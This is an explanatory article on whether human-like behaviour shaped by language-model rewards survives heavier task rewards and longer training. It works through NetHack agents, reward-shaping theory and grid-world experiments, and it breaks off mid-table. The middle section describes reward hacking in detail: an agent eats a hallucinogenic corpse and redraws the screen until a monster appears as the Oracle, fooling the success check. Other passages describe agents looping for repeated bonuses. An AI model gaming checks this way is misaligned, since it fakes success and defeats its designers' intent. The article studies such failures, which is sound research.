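# Whether human-like behaviour from language-model rewards survives longer and stronger training

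## How a language model's human expectations enter a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In recent years, researchers have used large language models to supply some of these rewards. Language models learn from human writing, and an agent trained partly on their judgments often ends up playing or moving more like a person. It is much less clear how long this lasts. The human-like behaviour could fade if the task itself comes to count for more, if training runs longer, or if the training method gets better at finding whatever earns the most reward.

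### An agent that plays for points

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player explores, fights monsters and collects gold. At every step, an agent playing it receives the current screen and picks an action, such as walking north or opening a door. The game then returns a reward, which in the simplest set-up is the change in score. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. At a closed door, an untrained agent might be about equally likely to open it, kick it or walk away. If opening doors tends to lead to points, training raises the probability of that action and lowers the others.

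Points that arrive later matter too, so training aims at the return rather than at the next reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definition:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, ten points on the next step count in full, and ten points two steps after that count as 8.1. The objective is to maximise expected return, so it omits anything the designers cared about but left out of the reward. Yang and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that was rewarded for both collecting items and winning. It circled one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

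### Why a language model's verdicts carry human expectations

People bring background expectations, which researchers call priors, to a new game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) altered a simple game so that familiar visual cues no longer meant what players assumed. Some of these changes increased the time people needed to finish the game from 2 minutes to over 20. An agent that begins with random behaviour and sees only the score has no such priors, and has to learn by trial and error that keys open doors.

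A language model has a second-hand version of these priors, because people have written down so much of what they take for granted. To train an agent on them, researchers must turn them into a numerical reward. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) used the short messages that NetHack prints on some screens, such as a notice that a door has opened. Their system sends a message to a language model, which labels it helpful or unhelpful for making progress. The system stores the label as a 1 or a 0, and the agent receives that number as reward whenever it triggers the message again. Over a run of 2 billion game steps, the language model labelled about 810,000 messages, usually no more than 0.04% of what the agent encountered.

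A lookup table covers only messages that the language model has already labelled. Zheng and colleagues therefore also trained a small classifier on the labels, which can generalise to similar wording. In a third version, the language model chooses the better of two messages, and a reward function is fitted to many such choices. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had introduced this method for the same game in *Motif*.

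Whichever version supplies the number, the last step is a weighted sum:

r_total = a1·r_LM + a2·r_task

Here r_task is the task reward (the score), r_LM is the language-model shaping reward, and a1 and a2 are the reward coefficients. Only the ratio of a1 to a2 affects which policy is best, because multiplying both by ten multiplies every return by ten and doesn't change how the policies rank.

In NetHack, the language model is asked about progress in the game, not about what a person would do. Its human expectations enter as a by-product of how it judges progress, and no one has checked them against a list. In other designs, the aim is explicit. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) used a prompted language model as the reward signal for objectives specified by a user. In a negotiation game, the resulting agents reached an average accuracy of 0.80 on those objectives, compared with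 0.84 for agents trained on the true reward.

A better language model may also not be a more human judge. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked more than 450 people and a range of models to assess 121 mostly new board games before playing them. GPT-5's estimates of the expected outcome were closer to the game-theoretic optimum than those of its predecessor, OpenAI's o3, with R² (1 for a perfect fit) rising from 0.71 to 0.82, but they fit people's estimates less well. People's own fit to the optimum was 0.62. Judging whole games differs from labelling messages during play, so this is only weak evidence that r_LM can lose some of its human content before the agent starts training on it.

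### Four routes for a human prior

The weighted sum is one of four ways a human prior can enter an agent. They put the prior in different places, so further training may affect it differently in each case.

If a1 stays above zero to the end of training, the prior remains part of the reward. The agent then optimizes for the language model's judgements as well as the score, and the best policy for the sum can differ from the best policy for the score alone. More training does not by itself work against human-like behaviour in this case, but the agent can still lose that behaviour if another policy gains more from the score than it gives up in reward from the language model.

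Many designers want the language model only as a temporary learning aid. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) stores language-model suggestions together with the agent's own best attempts, and nudges each policy update toward actions that resemble the stored ones. The weight on that nudge shrinks to zero as training proceeds, so that flaws in the model's advice are "naturally learned away". For the designers, a human habit that lowers the agent's score is such a flaw. It is less clear whether a harmless habit would also disappear. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), which studies a fading bonus that does not come from a language model, notes that once the bonus reaches zero the agent trains on the true reward, but nothing reverses the changes the bonus has already made.

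A shaping reward can also stay in place throughout training without changing which policies are best. In potential-based shaping, the language model gives every state s a score Φ(s), and the agent receives only the discounted change, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), when it moves from s to s′. Over a whole game these rewards cancel down to a constant that depends on the starting point. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, prove that the best policies for the task therefore remain the best, however wrong the scores. They checked this on a three-state toy problem with deliberately misleading scores up to 20 times the size of the task reward. They present the result as protection against a bad language model, but it also means that a human-like habit that lowers the task score gets no lasting support from this kind of reward either.

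The prior can instead be part of the starting policy. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a chess model that first learns to predict the next move in a large collection of human games. It then trains on puzzles with one correct move at each step, where a wrong move ends the attempt. The puzzle reward contains nothing about how people play, so human style persists only to the extent that the new training doesn't change it. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) builds a starting policy using plausible goals generated by a language model, without any task reward, before training on particular tasks.

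Finally, a human-like policy can serve as a reference policy, also called an anchor. The designers freeze it and penalise the agent throughout training for departing from it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, fitted anchors to small samples of recorded human driving, as little as 10 minutes in one case. They then trained a separate policy from scratch in simulation, with +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and a penalty for straying from the anchor. The new policy starts with no driving habits and the reward doesn't measure style, so the penalty is what makes it drive more like people. The prior here comes from recordings of people, not from a language model. The penalty pulls the agent towards the anchor for as long as it is applied, but the strength of that pull depends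 on the penalty's coefficient, and its usefulness depends on the anchor.

### Measuring the distance from a human-like policy

The usual measure of how far one policy departs from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a penalty based on it is called a KL penalty. The divergence is the average, over all actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, with each action weighted by its probability under one of the policies. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they become more different. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) averages over 651 possible driving actions.

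Suppose the NetHack agent's pet kitten blocks a corridor. The reference policy swaps places with the kitten 90% of the time and attacks it 10% of the time. The trained policy has drifted to 50% each. Weighting by the trained policy gives

0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

If the agent drifts further, until it attacks 90% of the time, the divergence rises to 1.76. With a penalty coefficient of 2, the agent loses about 1 unit of reward for the first drift and about 3.5 for the second, so attacking has to earn at least that much extra reward to make up for the loss.

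The size of the gap depends on which policy supplies the weights. Weighting by the reference policy instead of the trained policy reduces the gap from 0.51 to 0.37. For an agent that always attacks, the gap is 2.30 with the trained policy's weights but infinite with the reference policy's, because the agent never does something the reference does nine times in ten. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the trained policy's weights in its method for the board game Diplomacy, while Cornelisse and colleagues used the reference policy's weights for driving. Both call the result a KL penalty, but the two versions penalise the same departures from the reference policy by different amounts.

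### Neutral traits, costly traits and three kinds of pressure

Prior-derived behaviour is whatever the agent does because of expectations learned from human text or data, rather than because of the task reward. A neutral trait is prior-derived behaviour that neither raises nor lowers the task reward. For example, if two corridors to the stairs are equally long and equally dangerous, the agent might take the lit one, as a person might. Sparing the pet kitten in NetHack is a reward-lowering trait, since, as Klissarov and colleagues point out, killing it earns points.

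An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a1 is 1, and sparing the kitten earns 2 units from the language model but forgoes 5 units of task reward. Sparing it is then the better choice only while a2 is below 0.4. If choosing the lit corridor also earns 2 units but forgoes no task reward, it is the better choice at any value of a2. This assumes a perfect optimizer. A real one learns from noisy samples, and a difference of 2 units may be hard to detect once the score contributes thousands.

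Dilution is the decline of prior-derived behaviour as the task reward gains influence over the policy. The most direct cause is a larger task coefficient, a2, which can change which policy is best. Longer training means more updates toward the same goal. Its length can differ more than a hundredfold between studies of similar systems. Cornelisse and colleagues trained on 20 billion simulated driving steps, while an earlier project with a slower simulator managed 140 million. Stronger optimization, through a larger network, a better algorithm or a search through future moves, gets closer to the best policy for the given reward.

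Longer training and a stronger optimizer bring the agent closer to the best policy without changing what that policy is, so they don't necessarily erode human-like behaviour. If the best policy for r_total includes sparing the kitten, an agent that trains for longer should spare it more reliably. But if the agent spared the kitten only because it had not yet discovered that harming it earns points, more training should eventually end the habit.

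Whether a trait has survived also depends on what a study counts as human-like, and the studies do not share a definition. In work on language-model rewards, it has mostly meant resemblance to human play, such as staying alive longer or leaving the pet alone, judged by the researchers' own sense of how people play. Where records of human actions exist, it means agreement with them. Jacob and colleagues counted how often a program's first choice matched the move a person had made. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) still uses that count in chess and reports a rise from 60.1% to 66.1% on fast games by players rated above 3000. For driving, Cornelisse and colleagues compared simulated trajectories with logged ones and tested how well their cars drove among replays of human traffic. For language models that reason in text, the nearest equivalent is reasoning a person can read. None of these is a measure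 of safety. In the replay test, an anchor built from 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4% in the same comparison.

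## What NetHack agents show when the two rewards are mixed

The most direct way to test whether human-like play survives a heavier task reward would be to train separate agents on the language model's reward, the score, and various mixtures of the two, then compare how they play. Klissarov and colleagues came closest in 2023 with *Motif*. They trained all three kinds of agent in NetHack and described how each played, but used only one mixture for these descriptions. When they varied the mixture, they recorded only the score. Their language model, Llama 2, is now several generations old, but none of the work on the systems that followed *Motif* has repeated the comparison with a newer model.

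### How Motif builds its reward

NetHack prints a message on about 10% to 20% of its screens. To collect messages, Klissarov and colleagues trained an existing agent on the game score in ten separate runs of 1 billion steps, saving 100 games every 100 million steps. They drew 500,000 pairs from the roughly 10 million saved screens. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 wrote a short analysis of each pair, then picked the better message or neither.

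Llama 2 was prompted to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. If the trained agent kills a lot of monsters, that may reflect the prompt more than anything in human writing. Staying alive and leaving the pet alone weren't in the prompt, so those habits are more likely to come from what Llama 2 learned from human writing. Agents trained on Llama 2's judgements alone still did well without the scoring hints, though less well than with them.

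The next step turns choices into numbers. A small neural network, the reward model, gives each message m a value v(m), and training adjusts these values until they predict Llama 2's choices through the formula

P(a preferred to b) = e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b))

If an opened door has a value of 2 and a bumped wall has a value of 0, the predicted chance that Llama 2 prefers the door is about 88%. A verdict of "neither" counts as an even split.

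Klissarov and colleagues then rescaled the values to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and changed them in two ways before the agent received them:

r_LM(m) = v(m) / N(m)³ if v(m) is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

The reward for each message is divided by the cube of N(m), the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The first opened door gives the full reward, the second an eighth and the third a twenty-seventh, so all the repeats of a message together add up to only about a fifth of the reward for its first appearance. When the researchers removed this division, the agents got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2's preferences pushed the agents towards armour and weapons, which would be sensible for a human player, but the agents had no actions for using them.

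Finally, the agent is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The code that Klissarov and colleagues released trains the agent for 2 billion game steps. On the score task, both reward coefficients were 0.1. On tasks that reward the agent only for reaching a particular goal, the coefficient on the task reward was 10, and the coefficient on the language model's reward stayed at 0.1.

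### Three agents, three ways of playing

The agent trained only on Llama 2's judgements scored higher than the agent trained on the score itself, and the agent trained on both scored higher still. Klissarov and colleagues also compared how the agents played, using measures such as lifespan, experience level, monsters killed and gold collected.

| Trained on | Play on the score task | Killed its pet | Oracle task |
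|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Rushes down into levels it is too weak for | 99.4% | Never succeeds |
| Language-model reward only | Lives longest, fights more, gains experience | 33.4% | Never succeeds |
| Both | Fights well, but goes deeper and dies sooner | Not reported | Succeeds about 30% of the time, by a trick |

The mixed agent kept the fighting skills associated with the language model's reward, but gave up some survival time for more gold and greater depth. This is what one would expect if training on the score preserves behaviour that raises the score and erodes the rest. Adding the score made the agent play less cautiously, but the result comes from one mixture, with equal coefficients, after one length of training. It can't show how much further a larger coefficient on the score would have changed the agent's play.

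Klissarov and colleagues didn't compare any of the agents with records of human games, so their results don't measure how human-like any agent was.

### The pet that nobody counted

The pet in NetHack helps kill monsters. Killing it earns the agent points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points later. The score-trained agent killed its pet 99.4% of the time (± 0.63), while the agent trained on the language model's reward did so 33.4% of the time (± 25.14). Poor play doesn't explain the difference, because the agent trained on the language model's reward also had the higher score.

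The second margin is very wide. In the main experiments, the number after ± is the standard deviation across ten runs. If the same is true here, some runs probably spared the pet almost always while others killed it more than half the time. The average of a third would then reflect a habit that training produced in some runs but not others.

Llama 2 ranked a message about kicking the kitten among the lowest, which is some evidence of a human-like reluctance to hurt pets. But the agent received no penalty for the kick, because the reward rule sets everything below the median to zero. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that this rule discards the meaning at the bottom of the ranking in order to reduce noise.

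The ranking is weaker evidence of kindness to animals than it first appears, because the same list of least preferred messages includes the one for harmlessly swapping places with the kitten. The published list doesn't include the message for the pet's death, so it is unclear what reward, if any, the agent received for killing it.

A simpler explanation is that the agent mostly left its pet alone because it had little to gain from attacking it. If so, the habit should be easily lost. In the invented kitten example, the score's break-even coefficient was 0.4. Without the language model's 2 units for sparing the kitten, it is zero, so any positive coefficient makes killing the kitten worthwhile unless its help in fights is worth more than the points.

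This implies that an agent trained on both rewards would kill its pet much more often than a third of the time, provided that it discovers the extra points during training. Klissarov and colleagues trained such an agent but don't report how often it killed its pet, so their published results don't test this prediction.

### Turning up the score

Klissarov and colleagues varied the weight on the score. The agents scored best when this weight was around 0.1, about the same as the weight on the language model's reward. As the researchers raised it further, the agents' scores tended to fall, until they were no better than those of the agent trained on the score alone.

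With a perfect optimizer, agents would not score less when the score counts for more. Suppose policy A is best at a low score coefficient and policy B is best at a higher one. If B collected less score than A, raising the coefficient would have widened A's lead, and B could never have overtaken it. So the decline must come from imperfect training. The likely explanation is that the language model's reward gets the agent to learn survival and combat, which earn points much later, and that once the score far outweighs that reward, the agent settles for diving quickly into the dungeon. Part of the decline may also occur because a larger coefficient makes all the rewards larger, and PPO with fixed settings can be sensitive to their scale.

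The careful play probably disappears along with the score advantage at the largest coefficients, where the mixed agent scores no better than one that never had a language model. But equal scores can come from different ways of playing, and the sweep measured only the score. Without lifespans, experience levels or pet deaths for any of the larger coefficients, we can't tell whether the cautious style fades gradually or collapses at some point, or whether some habits outlast others.

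The effect of training length is also unclear. The training curves released with the code show average returns over the course of training, but not style of play. Finding out wouldn't take much compute. At the speed Klissarov and colleagues report, about 20,000 game steps per second on one graphics card, a full run takes a little over a day.

### Hallucinating the oracle

One of the goal tasks produced *Motif*'s best-known result. The agent receives a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle, a character found between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. With a task coefficient of 10, success adds 500 to the total reward, while a message one standard deviation better than average adds 0.1 the first time it appears. The task reward therefore dominates the total, although the agent must survive for thousands of steps to get it, and discounting reduces its value over that time.

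D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* compares three agents on the task of finding the Oracle. The agent trained on the task reward alone never found the Oracle and learned nothing. The agent trained on the language model's reward alone never found it either, and played in its usual careful way. The agent trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, but when the researchers watched it play, it almost never left the first level.

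The environment checks for success by looking for the Oracle's symbol in a square next to the agent. The mixed agent learned to make that symbol appear by hallucinating. It circles the first level for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse is hallucinogenic, then kills and eats it. While the agent hallucinates, the game draws every monster as a randomly chosen creature. The agent stands beside a monster without attacking and waits until the game draws it as the Oracle.

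A reader of D'Oro's post doubted that this could work. With about 385 kinds of monster in the game, the reader calculated, the agent would have to stand next to one for some 137 turns to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive that. *Motif*'s other lead author checked and found a further step, pressing Enter, which redraws the hallucinated creatures without letting any game time pass. The agent could do this repeatedly without giving the monster beside it a chance to attack.

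Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards each produce acceptable behaviour when an agent optimizes them separately, but unacceptable behaviour when it optimizes their sum. The name suggests that mixing the rewards causes the problem, which is only partly right. The agent trained on the task reward alone behaved acceptably because it couldn't do anything, as D'Oro more or less concedes by calling its behaviour incompetent. The success check had the same flaw before the rewards were mixed. The language model's reward gave the agent the skill to survive long enough to find that flaw, and a stronger optimizer might have found it with the task reward alone.

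In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the hallucinating agent among 26 cases of AI systems that reached solutions their designers hadn't foreseen. They argue that large pretrained models can make such failures worse, which fits this reading.

The case also shows that a dominant task reward can remove some human-like behaviour and leave the rest. The agent keeps its patience and survival skills because the trick depends on them. It has dropped habits that would get in the way, such as exploring deeper levels and fighting the monster next to it. It has also lost the understanding that finding the Oracle means going to where the Oracle is, which was the most human part of the task. Neither reward encoded that understanding in a form that could outweigh a reward of 500.

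Klissarov and colleagues then closed the loophole by counting success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating. The mixed agent still solved this version, though less often. So it could find the real Oracle, and had presumably settled on the trick because the trick was easier to learn or worked more often.

### A reworded prompt and a larger model

The trick also depended on the wording of the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for comments on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. With the task reward unchanged, the agent trained on the new judgements learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the Oracle there. On the score task, the rewording made no significant difference.

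This makes it hard to predict from the coefficients alone whether human-like behaviour will last. The coefficients were the same in both cases, but small changes in Llama 2's preferences were enough to steer training towards a different solution. Perhaps the second reward made the stairs slightly more attractive early in training, before the agent had met a yellow mold, but that is a guess.

Larger changes to the prompt could override the apparent kindness to pets. Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, and the resulting agent killed 150% more monsters than one trained with no stated goal. The game's request to confirm an attack on the little dog was among the messages that rose furthest in the ranking. The language model's preference about pets therefore depended on what else the prompt asked for.

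The size of the language model mattered too. Klissarov and colleagues compared the 7-billion, 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. On a task that required reaching the third level of the dungeon, larger models produced agents that succeeded more often. On the Oracle task, agents trained with the largest model succeeded much more consistently than the others. However, agents trained under the default prompt had solved this task by hallucinating. If these agents did the same, the largest model's greater knowledge of the game made their behaviour less human-like.

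The effect of model size may not hold for newer models. Zheng and colleagues reran *Motif* with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between them on either the score or the Oracle task. Perhaps the smaller model now contains enough information about early NetHack to judge the game's messages well. Neither comparison tested whether a larger model makes the agent's style more human or makes that style last longer.

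### What later systems measured

Zheng and colleagues built ONI, *Motif*'s most direct successor, which needs no library of saved games. They varied the coefficient on the language model's reward and measured how well the agents performed. For two of ONI's three ways of turning judgements into rewards, larger values worked better on tasks that give a reward only when the agent reaches the goal, and smaller values worked better on the score task. The third, which ranks pairs of messages as *Motif* does, was less sensitive to the coefficient.

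Zheng and colleagues recorded experience level, dungeon depth, gold and the number of places explored, but only for agents with no task reward. They removed that reward to see more clearly what the language model's reward encourages. This was sensible for their purpose, but it leaves us without those measurements for agents given both rewards, which are the ones that matter here. They also kept the Oracle task despite knowing about the trick, and reported success rates without describing how their agents succeeded.

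In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) avoided having to balance the two rewards by training without the score or any other task reward. They described five skills in words, such as exploring a level, going downstairs or trading with shopkeepers. A language model's preferences supplied a separate reward for each skill, and a program written by a larger language model chose which skill to use. The agent reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46% of games. A conventional agent reached them in 3.2%, even though it was rewarded for getting there as well as for its score.

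*MaestroMotif* also discards more of the language model's negative feedback than *Motif* did. It keeps only the top 15% of reward values for most skills, and the top 5% for exploration, and sets the rest to zero. The prompt tells the model to categorically reject anything that angers the player's god and, for the trading skill, warns against stealing from shops. But these offences can only go unrewarded, not penalised, which is the same weak protection that the pet had.

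None of these successors reports how the agent's style changes when the coefficients or the length of training are varied. *MaestroMotif* does report on agents trained by several methods to maximise the score alone. They collected plenty of points but seldom did what the game's players regard as progress, such as reaching the landmarks or dealing with shopkeepers.

Even that end point may shift as training improves. *Motif*'s score-trained agent rushed downwards and died, but according to Klissarov and colleagues in *MaestroMotif*, an agent can also score very highly by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), which trains NetHack agents on several hand-written rewards, describes the score as unbounded even for an agent that never leaves the first level. Hunger probably sets a limit in practice, as D'Oro's sceptical reader pointed out.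 One of the paper's agents learned to wait and heal for 99 steps at a time, which looks like human caution although its training involved no language model.

A stronger optimizer rewarded only for the score might therefore become very careful. It would live a long time and kill many monsters, so it could look like the more human player on *Motif*'s measures of survival, even though it spent the whole game fighting newts and rats near the entrance.

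## How the size and form of the extra reward decide the final behaviour

When Klissarov and colleagues raised the weight on the score in NetHack, they tracked the agents' points but not their style of play, so the experiment does not show whether the play stayed human-like. A perfect optimizer would end up with the policy that earns the largest weighted sum of the score and the language-model reward, so human-like behaviour would survive only if that policy included it.

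### Where the best policy switches

Take an invented game with only two policies. A human-like policy earns 10 per game from the language model and 60 from the task. A blunt policy, which goes straight for points, earns 4 from the language model and 100 from the task. The human-like policy is better when

10·a1 + 60·a2 > 4·a1 + 100·a2

which simplifies to a2/a1 < 6/40, or 0.15. At a ratio of 0.14, a perfect optimizer plays the human-like policy in every game. At 0.16 it plays the blunt one in every game. Tossing a coin between the two doesn't help, because the average of two totals is never higher than the larger one.

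Real games allow more than two policies, which can make the switch more gradual. Suppose a compromise policy earns 8 from the language model and 85 from the task. It becomes the best choice at a ratio of 0.08 and stays the best until about 0.27, when the blunt policy overtakes it. With thousands of possible compromises, the steps could be small enough to look like a gradual decline. But a compromise that earned 8 from the language model and only 70 from the task would never be the best choice, because one of the two extremes beats it at every ratio. Whether a human-like style disappears gradually or suddenly therefore depends on how good the game's available compromises are, which can't be determined from the coefficients alone.

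The threshold of 0.15 is the human-like policy's gain in language-model reward (6) divided by the task reward it loses (40). If the gain were 60 instead of 6, the threshold would be 1.5. So the equal coefficients in *Motif* don't mean that the two rewards had equal influence, and a ratio that preserves human-like play in one game may eliminate it in another.

### Traits that cost little

A neutral trait, such as taking the lit corridor, has no such threshold. If the number of possible policies is finite, a small enough a1 always leads the agent to do the task as well as possible and, among equally good ways of doing it, to pick the one the language model rates highest.

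Few traits have exactly no effect on the score, though. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step for the kitten to move out of the way reduces the value of all later points by 1%. If those points are worth 100, the agent loses 1 by waiting. If the language model's reward for waiting is 2, the habit survives until the weight on points is twice the weight on the language model's reward, a ratio of 2 (ignoring the small delay to later language-model rewards). Once the agent has learned to collect 10,000 points, it loses 100 by waiting, and the threshold ratio drops to 0.02.

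### Dilution at fixed coefficients

Human-like behaviour can therefore stop being part of the best available policy even if nobody changes the coefficients. *Motif* makes this more likely by dividing the reward for a message by the cube of its count, so all its appearances in a game together add up to at most about 1.2 times the reward for the first. The score has no such limit. Suppose that early in training a careful style gets 6 more reward from the language model than a reckless one but scores 20 fewer points. Later the agent is much better at collecting points, so being careful means scoring 400 fewer, while the advantage in language-model reward has grown only to 8. The threshold has fallen from 0.3 (6/20) to 0.02 (8/400), so an agent trained with a ratio of 0.1 throughout would have had reason to be careful at first and reckless later.

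The limit applies to each message separately, so new messages still earn the full reward. Killing a gecko and killing a newt produce different messages, and an agent that reaches new parts of the dungeon will see many more. This favours varied play, which is arguably human, but gives little reward for repeating a habit. Suppose a polite habit has a first value of 2 and loses the agent 0.01 points each time, with equal coefficients. The fifth occurrence earns 0.016 and the sixth 0.009, so a perfect optimizer that could keep count would be polite five times per game and then stop.

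Designers can't simply remove the limit, because *Motif*'s agents got stuck in loops without it. Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, found a similar problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 suggested five goals every ten steps. The agent trained on imagined sequences of play and earned a bonus for matching the suggested goals. When it could collect the bonus for the same goal repeatedly within a sequence, its performance fell significantly.

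### Rewards that cancel out

The form of the extra reward can matter more than its size. The clearest case is potential-based shaping, which adds only γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell first proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that no other form of shaping can guarantee this without knowledge of how the environment works.

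Suppose a language model scores the starting room 5, a lit corridor 9, a dark corridor 1 and the stairs, where the game ends, 0. If the extra reward for each move is the change in score, without discounting, the agent gets 9 − 5 = 4 for entering the lit corridor and 0 − 9 = −9 for leaving it for the stairs, a total of −5. Going through the dark corridor gives −4 and then −1, also a total of −5. The totals match because each corridor's score is added when the agent enters and subtracted when it leaves.

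Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, write out the general case. Over a game of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to

Σ γ^t·[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the score of every state between the first and the last appears twice, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. The starting score Φ(s_0) is fixed before the agent acts, so if the final term is zero, shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

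The same argument works from the middle of a game. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, the best action doesn't change.

The final term can reward the agent for finishing in a place the language model rates highly, unless the game never ends, in which case discounting shrinks the term to zero. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero at the last step, wherever the agent is, which Marek Grzes published in 2017.

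In 2003 Eric Wiewiora showed what potential-based shaping does during learning. Consider two agents that learn by updating a table of estimates Q(s, a). One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its estimates start out higher by Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their estimates differ by exactly Φ(s) for the whole of training. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the proof in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*. Each update moves an estimate in proportion to an error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. For the shaped agent, with task reward r, the error is

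r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

For the other agent, it is

r + γ·max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same terms in a different order. The two agents make identical corrections, so the gap between them never changes. They also rank the actions in each state identically, since Φ(s) raises every action's value by the same amount.

In this form, the language model's judgement acts as an initial estimate, which experience corrects. The proof covers only agents that store their estimates in a table, so it is only an analogy for an agent like *Motif*'s, which uses a neural network and PPO. But the theorem about the best policies doesn't depend on the learning method, so a perfectly trained agent would still drop a human-like habit that lowers its task reward.

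Shaping can still affect the final behaviour when two policies are equally good. If the lit and dark corridors are equally useful for the task, they remain equally good with shaping, but the agent may settle on the lit one because the early rewards led it there first. Neither the task reward nor the shaping reward would then favour switching to the dark corridor, or returning to the lit one if the agent drifted away.

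Much of what people would call style depends on the action rather than the state. For example, an agent can swap places with the kitten instead of attacking it. Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method to scores for actions, Φ(s, a). But to keep the guarantee, the agent has to add these scores back to its learned values when choosing actions, which removes their influence from the final policy as well.

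### Why most language-model rewards do change the best policy

*Motif* rewards the agent for opening a door and never subtracts that reward later. Because these rewards don't cancel out, the human expectations they reflect can last, but they can also interfere with the task.

Llama 2's judgements might have made a reasonable potential. Klissarov and colleagues point out that these judgements favour opening a door before the agent has gained anything by it, which makes the resulting reward resemble a value function, an estimate of future return. Ng, Harada and Russell had suggested the true value function as a good potential. *Motif* instead gives the agent a similar quantity directly as reward.

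Zhang and colleagues compared these two uses of the same judgement on simulated robot-arm tasks. They had GPT-4o divide each task into stages and write a short program that measures progress through them. One set of agents received the discounted change in progress plus a bonus for success. Another received the progress score itself as reward at every step. When the reward was the progress score, the success rate rose and then fell as training continued, while the reward per episode kept rising. The agents trained on changes in progress didn't show this decline.

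A likely reason is that raw progress rewards an agent for staying almost finished. If the arm holds an object just short of its target, at a progress of 0.9, it collects 0.9 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding it there forever earns a total of 90. If the reward is instead the change in progress, with the later value discounted, each step spent waiting there yields 0.99·0.9 − 0.9, a loss of 0.009. Zhang and colleagues say only that some failed attempts received high rewards, so it is a guess that their agents were stopping just short of the target. Still, the result shows that longer training can undo useful behaviour when the extra reward has the wrong form, even if the coefficients stay the same.

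Reward functions that language models write as code usually lack this protection. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and did not require the potential-based form. They note that even a one-time bonus may change which route the agent prefers, and that a bonus for every step can make it delay finishing.

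The extra reward helped in one task and hurt in another. In a task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an 8×8 grid, a reward written in a single attempt raised average success from 2.3% to 58.3%. The standard deviation was 47.3 points, which suggests that the agent either solved the task or failed almost completely. In a task where the agent must cross a gap in a strip of lava, success fell from 64.4% without the extra reward to 38.2% with it.

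### When the extra reward is too large

One of the rewards for the key-and-door task gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal, so fifty forward steps added up to as much reward as finishing. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of a novelty bonus, which doesn't come from a language model. It rewards the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has seen before. They tested three coefficients on two sizes of the key-and-door task, with ten runs each.

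| Coefficient on novelty bonus | Success, 5×5 grid | Success, 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
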